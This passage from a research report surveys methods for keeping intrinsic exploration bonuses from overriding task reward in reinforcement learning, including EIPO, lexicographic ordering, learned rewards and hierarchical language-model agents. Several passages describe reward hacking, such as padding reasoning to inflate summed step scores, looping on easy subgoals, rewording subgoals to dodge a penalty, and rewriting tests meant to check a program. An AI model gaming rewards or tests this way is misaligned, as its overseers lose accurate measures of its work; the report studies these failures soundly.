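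Normalisation causes a similar problem. If the agent divides each shaping reward by a running standard deviation, as Director's manager does with its returns, a bonus and the later penalty meant to cancel it may have different divisors. The mismatch is small if the divisor changes slowly and disappears if the divisor stays fixed within an episode.

The correction can also remove much of what made the bonus useful. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping whose initial Q-values include the potentials. Shaping with a fixed potential therefore acts like a set of initial value estimates, which the agent's experience gradually overwrites. That may be enough in a small grid, but in *Montezuma's Revenge* the PIES agent declined as its bonus ran out,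 which suggests that it still depended on the bonus halfway through training.

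## Can the extrinsic reward be given priority during training?

A designer can give the extrinsic reward priority, at least approximately, by limiting the influence of an ordinary novelty bonus while the agent learns. The bonus doesn't have to be turned into a difference of potentials. The most direct way is to require the agent to earn as much extrinsic reward as it could have earned without the bonus. Nobody knows that amount in advance, so the agent has to estimate it during training. Nearly all the evidence comes from flat agents.

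### A constraint on extrinsic return

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, by Chen, Hong and colleagues, introduces a method called Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO). It aims to solve

$$\max_\pi\; J_E(\pi) + \lambda J_I(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_E(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_E(\pi').$$

Taken literally, the constraint allows only policies with the best possible extrinsic return. The bonus therefore affects only which of these policies is selected, and the designer's loss is zero for every λ.

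Chen and colleagues handle the constraint with a Lagrangian, a standard technique that replaces a constraint with a penalty for breaking it. A number α, called the multiplier, sets the size of the penalty:

$$\min_{\alpha \ge 0}\; \max_\pi\; \Big[ J_E(\pi) + \lambda J_I(\pi) + \alpha\big(J_E(\pi) - \max_{\pi'} J_E(\pi')\big) \Big].$$

Collecting the terms in $J_E(\pi)$ gives the extrinsic reward a weight of $1+\alpha$, while the bonus keeps its weight of λ. The effective mixing weight is therefore $\lambda/(1+\alpha)$, so raising α has the same effect as lowering λ.

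In finish-or-wander with a constant bonus, λ = 3 and a discount of 0.95, an agent with α = 0 wanders forever. Its extrinsic return is 0, which is 10 short of the best, so α rises. Once α passes 2, the effective weight drops below 1 and finishing at once becomes the best policy. The shortfall is then zero and α stops changing.

#### Two policies that take turns

EIPO trains a mixed policy $\pi_M$ on both rewards and an extrinsic policy $\pi_E$ on extrinsic reward. The return of the extrinsic policy stands in for the unknown maximum. Training repeats three steps:

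1. The mixed policy acts, and the algorithm uses the resulting data to improve the extrinsic policy.
2. When the objective stops improving, the extrinsic policy acts, and the algorithm uses its data to improve the mixed policy.
3. When that also stops helping, the algorithm updates the multiplier, with step size $\eta$:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha - \eta\,\big[J_E(\pi_M) - J_E(\pi_E)\big].$$

If the mixed policy earns less extrinsic reward than the extrinsic policy, α rises and the bonus loses influence. If it earns more, α falls and the bonus gains influence.

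If the benchmark were the true maximum, α could never fall, because no policy can beat the maximum. It can fall in EIPO only because the extrinsic policy, which approximates that maximum, is still learning. The approximation is useful because the bonus gets more weight when it leads the mixed policy to a reward that the extrinsic policy has missed.

Chen and colleagues showed this in a small grid world. A spot at the top gave a reward of 1 for every step the agent spent there, and dots in a corridor at the bottom moved to new places every episode, so they kept producing a novelty bonus. An agent trained on the ordinary sum of the two rewards did worse than one trained on extrinsic reward alone, and EIPO did slightly better than both. α fell for about the first half million steps, levelled off as the agent found the reward, and then rose.

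#### Why the guarantee is only approximate

A benchmark that is still learning can also be too low. If neither policy has ever finished the task, both have an extrinsic return of 0, so the estimated shortfall is zero, the constraint appears to hold, and α does not change.

The estimate of the shortfall is uncertain. EIPO calculates it from the extrinsic policy's data alone, which works only if the two policies behave similarly. The derivation assumes that they are identical whenever the second step begins, but the published algorithm does nothing to make them identical. Chen and colleagues also replaced a value function that depends on α with one that does not, because networks had trouble learning the original while α kept changing.

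### What happened in 61 Atari games?

Chen and colleagues compared EIPO with several alternatives on 61 Atari games, using PPO as the learning algorithm and RND as the bonus, with at least five runs per game. Their main measure is the probability of improvement, which is the chance that a random run of one method outscores a random run of another on the same game. Ties count as half, and the results are averaged over games.

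The ordinary sum beat extrinsic-only training with a probability of 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52), so adding the bonus was about as likely to hurt as to help. EIPO beat extrinsic-only training with a probability of 0.65 (0.62 to 0.67), though its average score was lower in about a dozen games, mostly by small margins.

The table shows average scores in five games. "Rescaled" means the agent divides extrinsic rewards by a running measure of their spread before adding the bonus.

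| Game | Extrinsic only | RND | RND, rescaled | RND, decaying | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,217 | 2,485 |
| *James Bond* | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 12,322 | 15,352 |
| *Star Gunner* | 21,036 | 16,395 | 16,885 | 32,326 | 50,798 |
| *Venture* | 102 | 1,150 | 1,349 | 1,452 | 1,146 |
| *Gopher* | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 11,035 | 4,929 |

EIPO also rescales extrinsic rewards, which accounts for part of the difference between 0.49 and 0.65. In *James Bond*, the ordinary sum did badly. Rescaling alone brought the score back to the extrinsic-only level, and the constraint added a smaller improvement. But in *Star Gunner*, rescaling barely helped, and EIPO scored three times as much.

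Rescaling seems to lower scores in the games where the bonus is most useful. In the 30 games where the ordinary sum beat extrinsic-only training, its median score was 1.22 times as high. Rescaling reduced this ratio to 1.05, and EIPO brought it back up to 1.13. The most extreme drop was in *Gopher*, where rescaling cut the score by more than three quarters and EIPO recovered only about a fifth of the loss.

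EIPO still outperformed the ordinary sum of rewards after Chen and colleagues tuned λ, trying five values in each of six games. No rule for setting the bonus relative to the extrinsic reward helped consistently.

The gains were less consistent when the bonus came from ICM, which rewards prediction error. In *Kaboom*, the screen flashes bright colours when the player loses, which produces a large ICM bonus for losing. EIPO reduced the damage there but did poorly in *Enduro*. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its inability to switch the bonus off completely, since the effective weight $\lambda/(1+\alpha)$ is never exactly zero. Chen and colleagues had not retuned EIPO for ICM, so some of the weakness may come from its settings.

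### Reducing the bonus on a schedule

The simplest alternative is to lower λ steadily during training. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a fixed weight is equivalent to maximising extrinsic reward while requiring a certain amount of exploration. A requirement that never relaxes may keep the agent from the best policy. A schedule that ends at λ = 0 removes this conflict.

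But the designer has to guess when the agent will have explored enough. If the guess is wrong, the agent can get worse as its bonus runs out, as the PIES agent did in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021) varied how quickly the bonus fades with experience in two small environments. A bonus that faded slowly disrupted training, and one that faded quickly hardly affected exploration.

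In the Atari comparison, EIPO beat a linearly decaying bonus with a probability of 0.59. α rose in most games, as it would under a good schedule, but fell in some. In *Carnival*, α fell late in training just as the score jumped, a response that is impossible under a schedule that only reduces the bonus.

### One policy to explore and another to do the task

Schäfer and colleagues also tested a more thorough separation, using two policies. One explores and trains on the sum of the two rewards. The other, which the designer keeps, learns from the explorer's data but trains on extrinsic reward alone. Its mixing weight is zero throughout, so the bonus can affect the data it learns from but not its training objective.

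One of their environments, DeepSea, is a grid where the agent moves down one row per step and must keep moving right to reach a reward. Exploring naturally leads the agent to that reward. Two of the three versions of the method came close to the best return at almost all of the nine values of λ tested, which ranged from 0.01 to 100. In the other environment, Hallway, exploring conflicts with maximizing reward, because the agent earns the most by walking to a goal and staying there. None of the methods learned much in Hallway when λ was very large or very small.

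Average returns in Hallway were also mixed. With ICM and a standard learning algorithm called A2C, separating the policies raised the average from 0.64 to 0.97 in a long hallway with empty cells beyond the goal, but lowered it from 1.16 to 0.52 in a hallway that ended at the goal. The goal was equally far from the start in both hallways. Each setup was run only five times, and the returns varied widely.

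The weakness of this approach is that the task policy has few relevant examples to learn from if the explorer rarely takes the actions the task policy would take. The A2C version compensates by weighting each example by the task policy's probability of taking that action divided by the explorer's. An action that the task policy would take 90% of the time and the explorer 1% of the time gets a weight of 90, so a few lucky or unlucky examples can dominate an update. Schäfer and colleagues found that sudden drops in return tended to coincide with unstable weights. Penalising the two policies for diverging reduced the problem.

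That penalty can hurt performance when the task policy has not found any reward. Chen and colleagues adapted the method for their Atari comparison, using a penalty that kept the mixed policy close to the task policy. The adapted method scored 0 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where training on the ordinary sum of rewards scored 2,280. Perhaps the mixed policy could not explore properly while staying close to a task policy that had not yet found any reward.

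*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) uses several exploration policies, each with its own intrinsic reward. The algorithm estimates how changes to each exploration policy would affect extrinsic return and uses those estimates to update a base policy, whose only objective is extrinsic reward.

#### Separate managers in a hierarchical agent

*DHP* (Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri, 2025) applies the separation to the upper level of a hierarchy. Its method, Discrete Hierarchical Planning, has two managers that share a worker. An exploring manager, trained only on intrinsic reward, controls the agent for a set number of steps before a planning manager takes over. The planning manager never receives the novelty bonus. It breaks a route to a given goal into subgoals and earns reward when the worker can reach each one.

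In a maze of 25 rooms, the agent reached the goal in 99% of episodes, with an average path of 71 steps. The best earlier method reached it in 82% of episodes, with an average path of 158 steps, according to results Sharma and colleagues took from that method's own paper. The two methods differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having two managers.

A second experiment shows that the choice of bonus still matters after the separation. Sharma and colleagues first gave the explorer a bonus like Director's, which rewards reaching states that a network reconstructs poorly. The explorer went to an unfamiliar state and stayed near it, and the planning manager learned poorly from this data. They then rewarded the explorer for unfamiliar transitions and path segments, and gave it a memory of where it had been. The planning manager did much better, although its reward had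 not changed.

### Putting the rewards in strict order

A lexicographic method ranks actions by the most important reward and uses the next reward only to break ties. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple version for flat agents. The agent learns a separate Q-function for each reward. It keeps every action whose value under the most important reward is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best, then picks from these by the next reward. With extrinsic reward first and the bonus second, the designer doesn't need a mixing weight.

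They prove that, under standard conditions, the agent converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if $\tau$ is smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions. A designer usually can't know that difference. But they also prove that, for any tolerance $\tau$, the eventual loss in the first reward is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$.

Finish-or-wander shows how a small tolerance can still cause a large loss. Finishing is worth 10 in extrinsic return, and wandering once before finishing is worth 9.5. With a tolerance below 0.5, the agent finishes at once. With a tolerance of 0.5, a version that learns by Q-learning treats both actions as acceptable and wanders for the bonus. It then faces the same decision, so it wanders again and never finishes. It loses 10, which equals the limit, $0.5/(1-0.95)$.

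Strict order can also hinder exploration. Before the agent finds any extrinsic reward, all actions tie and the bonus alone determines its choice, as the designer would want. But suppose the agent discovers "leave", worth 4, before it discovers "finish", worth 10. Leaving at once is now worth 4, while wandering and then leaving is worth 3.8. With a tolerance below 0.2, the bonus no longer has any influence, and only random actions can lead the agent to the better reward. EIPO is more flexible because its bonus keeps some weight.

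Skalse and colleagues also describe a version with Lagrange multipliers, which works much like EIPO. It waits for the value of the first objective to settle, records that value, and then improves the second objective while keeping the first near the recorded value. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, warn that earlier lexicographic methods sometimes failed to reach the goal.

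Encoding a strict priority order in a single number is risky. *EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a reward for training a language model to write research ideas, based on nine yes-or-no criteria, five of them primary. If a draft meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number of all criteria it meets. By this formula, a draft that meets all nine criteria earns 5, while a draft that meets only three primary criteria and all four secondary ones earns 7, the highest possible reward.

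### Changing the weight from state to state

EIPO uses the same weight everywhere at a given point in training. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, let the weight depend on the state. Their flat agent trains on

$$r^E_t + c\,\beta(s_t)\,r^I_t,$$

where the designer fixes $c$ and a small network supplies $\beta(s_t)$. The network learns to make the weighted bonus correlate with the extrinsic return that follows, so the bonus should grow in states that lead to reward and shrink elsewhere. In MiniGrid, a set of small grid tasks with sparse rewards, the method learned faster and more steadily than a fixed weight.

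This gives extrinsic reward much weaker priority than a constraint does. Until the agent earns some extrinsic reward, there is no correlation to measure, and a penalty holds β near its preset value. The correlation can also mislead, because states just before the goal precede high returns whether or not exploring them helps, so the agent may receive a larger bonus for lingering there. Marklund and colleagues give a similar three-state example, in which a small extra reward for a useful state kept the agent from moving on. The bonus would otherwise shrink as those states became familiar, but Nguyen and Nguyen standardise it within each batch of data, so the most surprising transitions still earn a bonus even when none is very surprising.

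### Learning an intrinsic reward from its effects

Bilevel methods judge an intrinsic reward by the extrinsic return of the agent it trains. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, by Zheng, Oh and Singh, gives a simple version called LIRPG. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters and $\phi$ the parameters of the intrinsic reward. Each round has two updates, with step sizes $a$ and $b$:

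$$\theta' = \theta + a\,\nabla_\theta\big[J_E(\theta) + \lambda J_I(\theta,\phi)\big], \qquad \phi' = \phi + b\,\nabla_\phi J_E(\theta').$$

LIRPG trains the policy on the sum of the extrinsic and intrinsic rewards. It then adjusts the intrinsic reward in the direction that would have made the policy update better for extrinsic return. In tests on Atari games and simulated robots, LIRPG outperformed extrinsic-only training on most but not all tasks.

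LIRPG estimates the intrinsic reward's effect over only one policy update. Zhang, Stadie and Ba (2020), in *Learning Intrinsic Rewards as a Bi-Level Optimization Problem*, instead train the policy network to respond directly to changes in the intrinsic reward, so that the algorithm can estimate the effect of those changes without working back through the updates. Their agents ended up performing better than LIRPG and PPO on the simulated robot tasks tested, but often learned more slowly at first.

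*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) presents BARFI, a method that learns how to weight a designer's auxiliary reward, which may be good or bad, in each state. It does this by estimating how the weights affect the policy that training settles on. The table gives average returns in two standard control tasks.

| Task and auxiliary reward | Plain sum | BARFI |
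|---|---|---|
| CartPole, rewards good actions | 498.9 | 487.2 |
| CartPole, rewards bad actions | 9.0 | 475.5 |
| MountainCar, rewards good actions | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| MountainCar, rewards high speed | 0.63 | 0.90 |

BARFI lost very little performance when the auxiliary reward was good and prevented most of the damage when it was bad. In a grid world, Gupta and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 50 for entering the central square and 100 for reaching the goal. The reward for entering the central square can make an agent circle the centre indefinitely, much as a meta-controller might keep returning to an easy subgoal. BARFI learned to penalise entering that square.

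These methods need a policy that responds smoothly to the intrinsic reward. In finish-or-wander, a perfectly trained agent's extrinsic return changes only as λ passes 1, so the gradient is zero everywhere else and can't be used to tell which way to adjust λ. Policies in training are partly random, which smooths the jump, but Bahrpeyma notes that no theorem guarantees that LIRPG preserves the best policy.

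*Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024) avoids these gradients by treating the reward function as an agent and training it by ordinary reinforcement learning over many tasks. On new versions of simulated robot-arm tasks, policies trained on the learned reward for 4,000 steps succeeded more often than policies trained on a hand-designed one. But the reward function had already been trained on similar tasks, so the method would be less useful to a designer with only one task.

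### Applying the constraint to a meta-controller

No published experiment appears to have applied EIPO's constraint to a meta-controller, so the argument below is based on reasoning rather than evidence. Klissarov and colleagues mention a related 2022 proposal by Zahavy and colleagues that uses Lagrange multipliers to balance the reward for training an option against the environment's reward, but it concerns the lower level's reward.

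The basic change would be easy to make in an agent like Director, whose manager already has separate critics for the two rewards. The designer would add a second manager trained only on extrinsic reward and adjust α by comparing the two managers' extrinsic returns. However, both managers depend on a controller that is still learning, which complicates this approach.

Write $J_E(\mu, c)$ for the extrinsic return of meta-controller $\mu$ with controller $c$. The agent's total shortfall splits into two parts:

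$$\underbrace{\max_{\mu',c'} J_E(\mu',c') - \max_{\mu'} J_E(\mu',c)}_{\text{limits of the controller}} \;+\; \underbrace{\max_{\mu'} J_E(\mu',c) - J_E(\mu,c)}_{\text{poor choice of subgoals}}.$$

The constraint applies only to the choice of subgoals. If the controller always walks through a hazard, both meta-controllers receive the same penalty and α doesn't change.

The benchmark, $\max_{\mu'} J_E(\mu',c)$, also changes as the controller learns. Suppose the controller can leave for an extrinsic reward of 4 but can't yet finish for 10, and both meta-controllers choose to leave. When the controller learns to finish, the benchmark rises from 4 to 10. But the extrinsic meta-controller will keep leaving until it tries the other subgoal again, so the measured shortfall stays at zero while the true shortfall is 6.

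An improving controller can also cause EIPO to change α when it shouldn't. Suppose both meta-controllers always choose a subgoal worth 10, and the controller's success rate has just risen from 50% to 70%. The actual return is now 7, but the extrinsic critic learned from older data and still predicts 5. EIPO estimates the shortfall from differences between actual and predicted returns, so it would credit the mixed meta-controller with an advantage of 2 and lower α. This would give the bonus more influence even though the two meta-controllers make identical choices.

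The two meta-controllers would also affect each other through the controller they share. If the mixed one keeps sending the controller to unfamiliar places, the controller gets more practice there and less on the subgoals the extrinsic one needs. Giving each meta-controller its own controller would prevent this, but it would roughly double the training and make the two agents less similar, and EIPO's estimates require the agents to be similar.

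A designer could reduce these problems by freezing the controller at intervals, letting both critics catch up, updating α and then resuming training. Freezing would make the comparison fair for the skills the controller has at that moment, but the extrinsic meta-controller would still have to retry subgoals that used to fail. Getting the controller to settle sooner should also help. *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a hierarchical agent converged faster when its lower level received some extrinsic reward.

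## Does the same problem arise in language-model agents that plan and delegate?

The same problem can arise in language-model agents, because a language model that sets subgoals is a meta-controller, and a designer can add an intrinsic term to its reward. But there appears to be no published case of a language-model planner whose subgoal, process or curiosity reward rose while its task success fell. Some planners don't learn from reward, and the intrinsic terms in other planners' rewards seem fairly harmless.

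A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To use it as an agent, a designer describes the situation in the model's prompt and treats part of its output as an action, such as "go to fridge". When these agents are hierarchical, many researchers call the upper level the planner and the lower level the executor.

Three recent systems assign rewards differently. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains both levels on one reward. *Multi²* (Park and Kwon, 2026) gives only the executor a subgoal reward. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) train an upper level that steers a sequence model from inside. The sequence model works much like a language model but predicts actions instead of words.

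| System | Upper level learns from | Lower level learns from |
|---|---|---|
| HiPER | task reward minus small penalties | the same reward |
| Multi² | examples of good subgoals | task reward + subgoal reward |
| Kobayashi and colleagues | task reward | examples of expert behaviour |

### HiPER: one model at both levels

In HiPER, a single language model both plans and acts. At every turn it writes a decision to keep or switch its subgoal, then the subgoal, then one action. It receives no reward for reaching a subgoal. In one household task, the model set the subgoal "find and cool a cup", kept it while searching three countertops, and switched as soon as it had picked up a cup.

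All three decisions learn from the same reward, but HiPER measures each against a different expectation. Let $V_{\text{high}}(s)$ be the return the model expects when it is about to choose a new subgoal, and $V_{\text{low}}(s,g)$ the return it expects while pursuing subgoal $g$. If a subgoal lasts $d$ turns, takes the agent from $s$ to $s'$ and collects discounted reward $R$ on the way, the basic credit for choosing it is

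$$R + \gamma^d\, V_{\text{high}}(s') - V_{\text{high}}(s).$$

The exponent $d$ makes the discounting correct, unlike in h-DQN. Suppose success is worth 10, and the model has a 50% chance of success before it looks for a cup and a 70% chance once it has one. Without discounting, the credit for reaching the subgoal is 7 − 5 = 2.

An individual action earns credit for the reward it brings plus any rise in $V_{\text{low}}$. On the last turn of a subgoal, HiPER uses $V_{\text{high}}$ instead of $V_{\text{low}}$ for the new state, so the executor gets credit for reaching a state from which the planner can do well. HAAR's lower level also learned from the upper level's estimates. To decide whether to keep or switch subgoals, HiPER compares $V_{\text{high}}(s)$ with $V_{\text{low}}(s,g)$ for the old subgoal, and encourages switching when a new subgoal has the higher estimated value.

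Peng and colleagues tested HiPER on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. With a 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER succeeded in 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.3% of WebShop tasks, averaged over three runs. The best earlier method, a flat one called GiGPO, reached 90.8% and 75.2%.

#### A penalty for keeping the subgoal

HiPER's planner has a mixed reward, although Peng and colleagues write that HiPER learns useful planning from "outcome-only rewards". According to an appendix, the model receives 10 for success, loses 0.1 for each turn in the wrong format, and loses a further amount for each turn on which it keeps its subgoal. The second penalty is meant to stop the model from holding one subgoal for the whole episode. Both penalties are intrinsic as this report uses the term.

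The penalty for keeping a subgoal matters a great deal. Peng and colleagues varied it on ALFWorld with a model of 1.5 billion parameters:

| Penalty per turn | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 76.6% | 90.9% | 92.9% | 95.3% | 92.6% | 91.8% |

Without the penalty, HiPER did worse than two flat methods that used the same three-part format, PPO (81.3%) and GiGPO (91.1%). So its lead in this test depended on the intrinsic term, and the new way of assigning credit wasn't enough by itself.

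This experiment also compares six weights on an intrinsic term that affects the upper level, a kind of test that Director lacked. The term affects the executor too, since both levels share the reward. Success peaks at a weight of 0.3 and then falls, as it would if the penalty had begun to pull the model away from the task, but the drop is only 3.5 points and the table gives no margin of error.

A rough calculation suggests why large penalties did so little harm. An ALFWorld episode can last 50 turns, so at 0.3 per turn a model that always kept its subgoal could lose about 15, more than the reward for success. But the model can avoid the whole penalty by "switching" every turn to a reworded version of the same subgoal, without changing any of its actions. A policy can therefore have the best possible success rate and no penalty. By the limit on the loss, a perfectly trained model would then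 lose no task success at any weight, but it would stop committing to subgoals. The trained models did not go that far. They switched more often early in training, then settled into keeping subgoals for several turns.

### Multi²: a subgoal reward for the executor only

Park and Kwon train the planner by imitation, using subgoals extracted from recordings of GPT-4-Turbo doing the tasks. They train the executor by reinforcement learning, first on recorded data and then by acting in the environment while the planner stays fixed. The planner and executor use the same underlying language model, with a separate small set of added parameters for each.

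In ALFWorld, the environment gives a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. Park and Kwon keep this reward and give the executor another 1 for each subgoal it completes. If the task is to examine a book under a desk lamp, the executor earns a subgoal reward for fetching the book and another for using the lamp. They do the same in TextCraft, a text-based crafting game. ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, already rewards partial progress, so they add no subgoal rewards there.

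No reward affects this planner's choices, so an intrinsic reward can't draw it away from the task, but the task reward also can't correct it if it imitates a bad plan. That seems to have been a small problem in practice, since Park and Kwon attributed to the planner 2 of 54 failures on familiar kinds of ALFWorld task and 4 of 68 on unfamiliar ones.

The executor's reward looks riskier. In the earlier example of subgoal loops, a repeated subgoal reward had to stay below a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the final reward to prevent looping under correct discounting, but here each subgoal reward equals the final reward. The executor could exploit this only by making the planner issue the same subgoal again, perhaps by putting the book back. The planner has no incentive to reissue it, and a penalty keeps the executor close to the behaviour it learned from recorded data. Park and Kwon report no such loops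 in Multi².

With an 8-billion-parameter model, Multi² completed 35.6% of TextCraft tasks, compared with 9.5% for Glider, an earlier hierarchical method. On ALFWorld, Multi² scored 57.9% to Glider's 43.6% on familiar kinds of task and 56.4% to 37.9% on unfamiliar ones, though Glider did better on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks. Training the planner by reinforcement learning as well cut Multi²'s TextCraft score to 18%. None of the tests removed the subgoal reward, so they don't show whether it helped or hurt.

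The ALFWorld scores in the two papers are not comparable. GRPO, a standard flat method, scored 71.1% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model in Peng and colleagues' tests, but only 7.5% with a larger model from the same family in Park and Kwon's. One possible reason is that HiPER's prompts list the actions available at each turn.

Other designers do reward the planner. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, discussed earlier, adds a designed reward at each level. *HIPIF* (2026) scores every step by whether the whole task succeeded, then subtracts penalties for subgoals that end in an error and for repeating an action that changes nothing. A competent agent can avoid most of these penalties, so they should seldom conflict with task success. *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (2025) points out that if task success is the only reward, a capable executor can earn the planner a high reward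 despite a bad plan. It instead rewards the planner partly for how much a plan helps two executors, an expert and a novice.

Better subgoals may help less than expected. *SCOPE* (2025) found that replacing a language model's subgoals with hand-made ones raised the success rate in TextCraft by only 2%.

### Steering a model from inside

Kobayashi and colleagues' planner doesn't write its subgoals in words. Their method has three stages:

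1. A sequence model learns to predict the next action of expert agents that visit coloured places in a set order. The recordings contain no rewards or subgoal labels.
2. The researchers freeze this model and train a second network, the metacontroller, to adjust its internal activations. The metacontroller also learns from recordings alone, by helping the frozen model predict actions. It can hold one adjustment for many steps before changing it.
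3. A new policy learns by reinforcement learning which adjustments to make, while everything else stays fixed. It receives one reward, for visiting a whole sequence of places correctly.

The adjustments acted like options. One might send the agent to the blue place. In a simulated four-legged robot, the metacontroller changed its adjustment almost exactly when the expert changed subgoals, even though it wasn't given the timing of those changes.

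The tasks in the third stage used longer sequences in new orders. Choosing one action at a time, the pretrained model had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of success, so ordinary reinforcement learning had almost no successes to learn from. The new method reached a high success rate, while none of the alternatives succeeded within a million episodes. One alternative, which trained the sequence model and the metacontroller together, usually learned to switch only once, at the start.

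In this report's terms, the upper level has λ = 0. Kobayashi and colleagues deal with sparse reward by giving the upper level useful options to explore with, so they don't need a bonus. But the options still come from imitating experts, whose habits limit what the upper level can choose. Kobayashi and colleagues tested the method in a grid world and on a simulated robot, and they caution that it has not yet been shown to work on larger models and tasks.

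### Are formatting rewards intrinsic?

Language models trained to solve maths problems often receive one reward for a correct answer and another for putting their reasoning and answer in the required format. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) call the correctness reward extrinsic and the formatting reward intrinsic in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that only correctness is the goal, and that the format helps the model organise its reasoning and lets a program check the answer.

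Whether the format of an answer is part of the task depends on the job. It is when other software has to read the output, because a badly formatted answer is then useless.

Ayoub and colleagues study flat agents and want shorter reasoning without a loss of accuracy. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, report that nearly all training software for language models sets γ to 1, so a correct answer earns the same however long it takes. Ayoub and colleagues discount the correctness reward only:

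$$R = \gamma^K r^E + r^F,$$

where $K$ is the number of reasoning tokens, $r^E$ is the correctness reward and $r^F$ is the formatting reward.

A made-up example shows the effect of discounting both rewards. Let the intrinsic reward for correct formatting, $r^F$, be 0.5 and γ be 0.999, and suppose a hard problem takes 1,000 tokens of reasoning for a 10% chance of a correct answer worth 1. If the model gives up at once but formats its response correctly, it earns 0.5. If both rewards are discounted, trying earns $0.368 \times (0.1 + 0.5) \approx 0.22$ on average, so the model does better to give up. If only the correctness reward is discounted, trying earns $0.368 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \approx 0.54$ on average, so it does better to try. Leaving the intrinsic reward undiscounted therefore keeps it from giving the model a reason to stop reasoning early.

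The two rewards hardly conflict, because a model can format its answer properly whether or not the answer is right. Discounting is the greater risk to accuracy. If 200 tokens of reasoning give 90% accuracy and 50 tokens give 80%, the shorter reasoning has the higher expected discounted reward once γ falls below about 0.9992. Ayoub and colleagues prove that, if there are finitely many policies and γ is close enough to 1, the policy with the highest expected discounted reward is among the most accurate and, of those, reaches correct answers in the fewest steps.

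On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, discounting shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's responses by 22% and left its accuracy at 91.1%. Ayoub and colleagues chose the discount factor partly because it preserved accuracy in training, so a designer who guessed the value might do worse. When they counted every token in $K$ instead of only the reasoning, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, because the model sometimes left out formatting tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

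### Has anyone documented a conflict?

Studies of language-model planners have found hacking of a single reward and failures at run time, but no clear conflict between mixed rewards. This is weak reassurance because both Peng et al. and Park and Kwon report task success without tracking the intrinsic reward separately, so they could have missed a modest conflict.

The closest thing to a conflict comes from process rewards, which score each step of a model's reasoning. *RSPO* (2026) warns that these may be inconsistent with the reward for the final outcome. According to Yang and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues traced one kind of reward hacking to adding up the step scores. Five steps that score 0.9 each total 4.5, and ten total 9, so a model can earn more by padding its reasoning, much as a meta-controller can earn more by repeating an easy subgoal. Cheng and colleagues greatly reduced the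 problem by using the lowest future score instead of the sum, since extra steps can't raise a minimum. Their work concerns reasoning by a single model, not a planner with an executor. Motif is a better-documented case of two rewards combining badly, but its agent was a non-hierarchical game player.

**Reward hacking** can occur with a single reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys cases that range from padding answers to rewriting the tests meant to check a program. The reward in these cases is the designer's own imperfect measure of success, so setting λ to zero would not help.

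A model can also fail to learn a useful skill without reward hacking. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) trained models to ask questions before answering, with a reward only for the outcome. The reward rose during training, but the models got no better at asking informative questions, and sometimes got worse. A good question earned little reward because the models often failed to use the answer. A bonus for informative questions might help, but it would bring back the risks of mixing rewards.

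Failures at run time can look much like distraction. Park and Kwon describe "objective drift", where an agent gradually loses track of its goal. In a ScienceWorld task that required finding a plant and moving it to a box, one agent kept focusing on the same cherry tree, and another kept trying to enter a room by a name the game didn't recognise. Both ran on prompts alone, with no training on the task's reward, so a conflict between rewards in that training can't be the cause. A planner can also plan badly before any reinforcement learning begins. The one Hounwanou and colleagues tested produced only about half of the expected subgoals on 20 small grid tasks.

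## Should the extrinsic reward always win?

The extrinsic reward should not always win during training. Even if a designer judges finished agents by extrinsic reward alone, training them on a different reward can produce better results, because agents have limited time, memory and foresight. And if the extrinsic reward poorly represents what people want, giving it strict priority makes the agent follow it even where it is wrong. The experiments below used agents without a hierarchy, and the proposals for representing people's wishes are largely untested.

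### The optimal-rewards problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the reward an agent learns from and the measure that decides how well it has done. They were thinking of evolution, where animals find play and exploration rewarding although natural selection depends only on reproductive success. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, restates the idea for a designer who must choose a reward $R$ from some set $\mathcal{R}$:

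$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,U_E(h) \;\big|\; h \sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\big].$$

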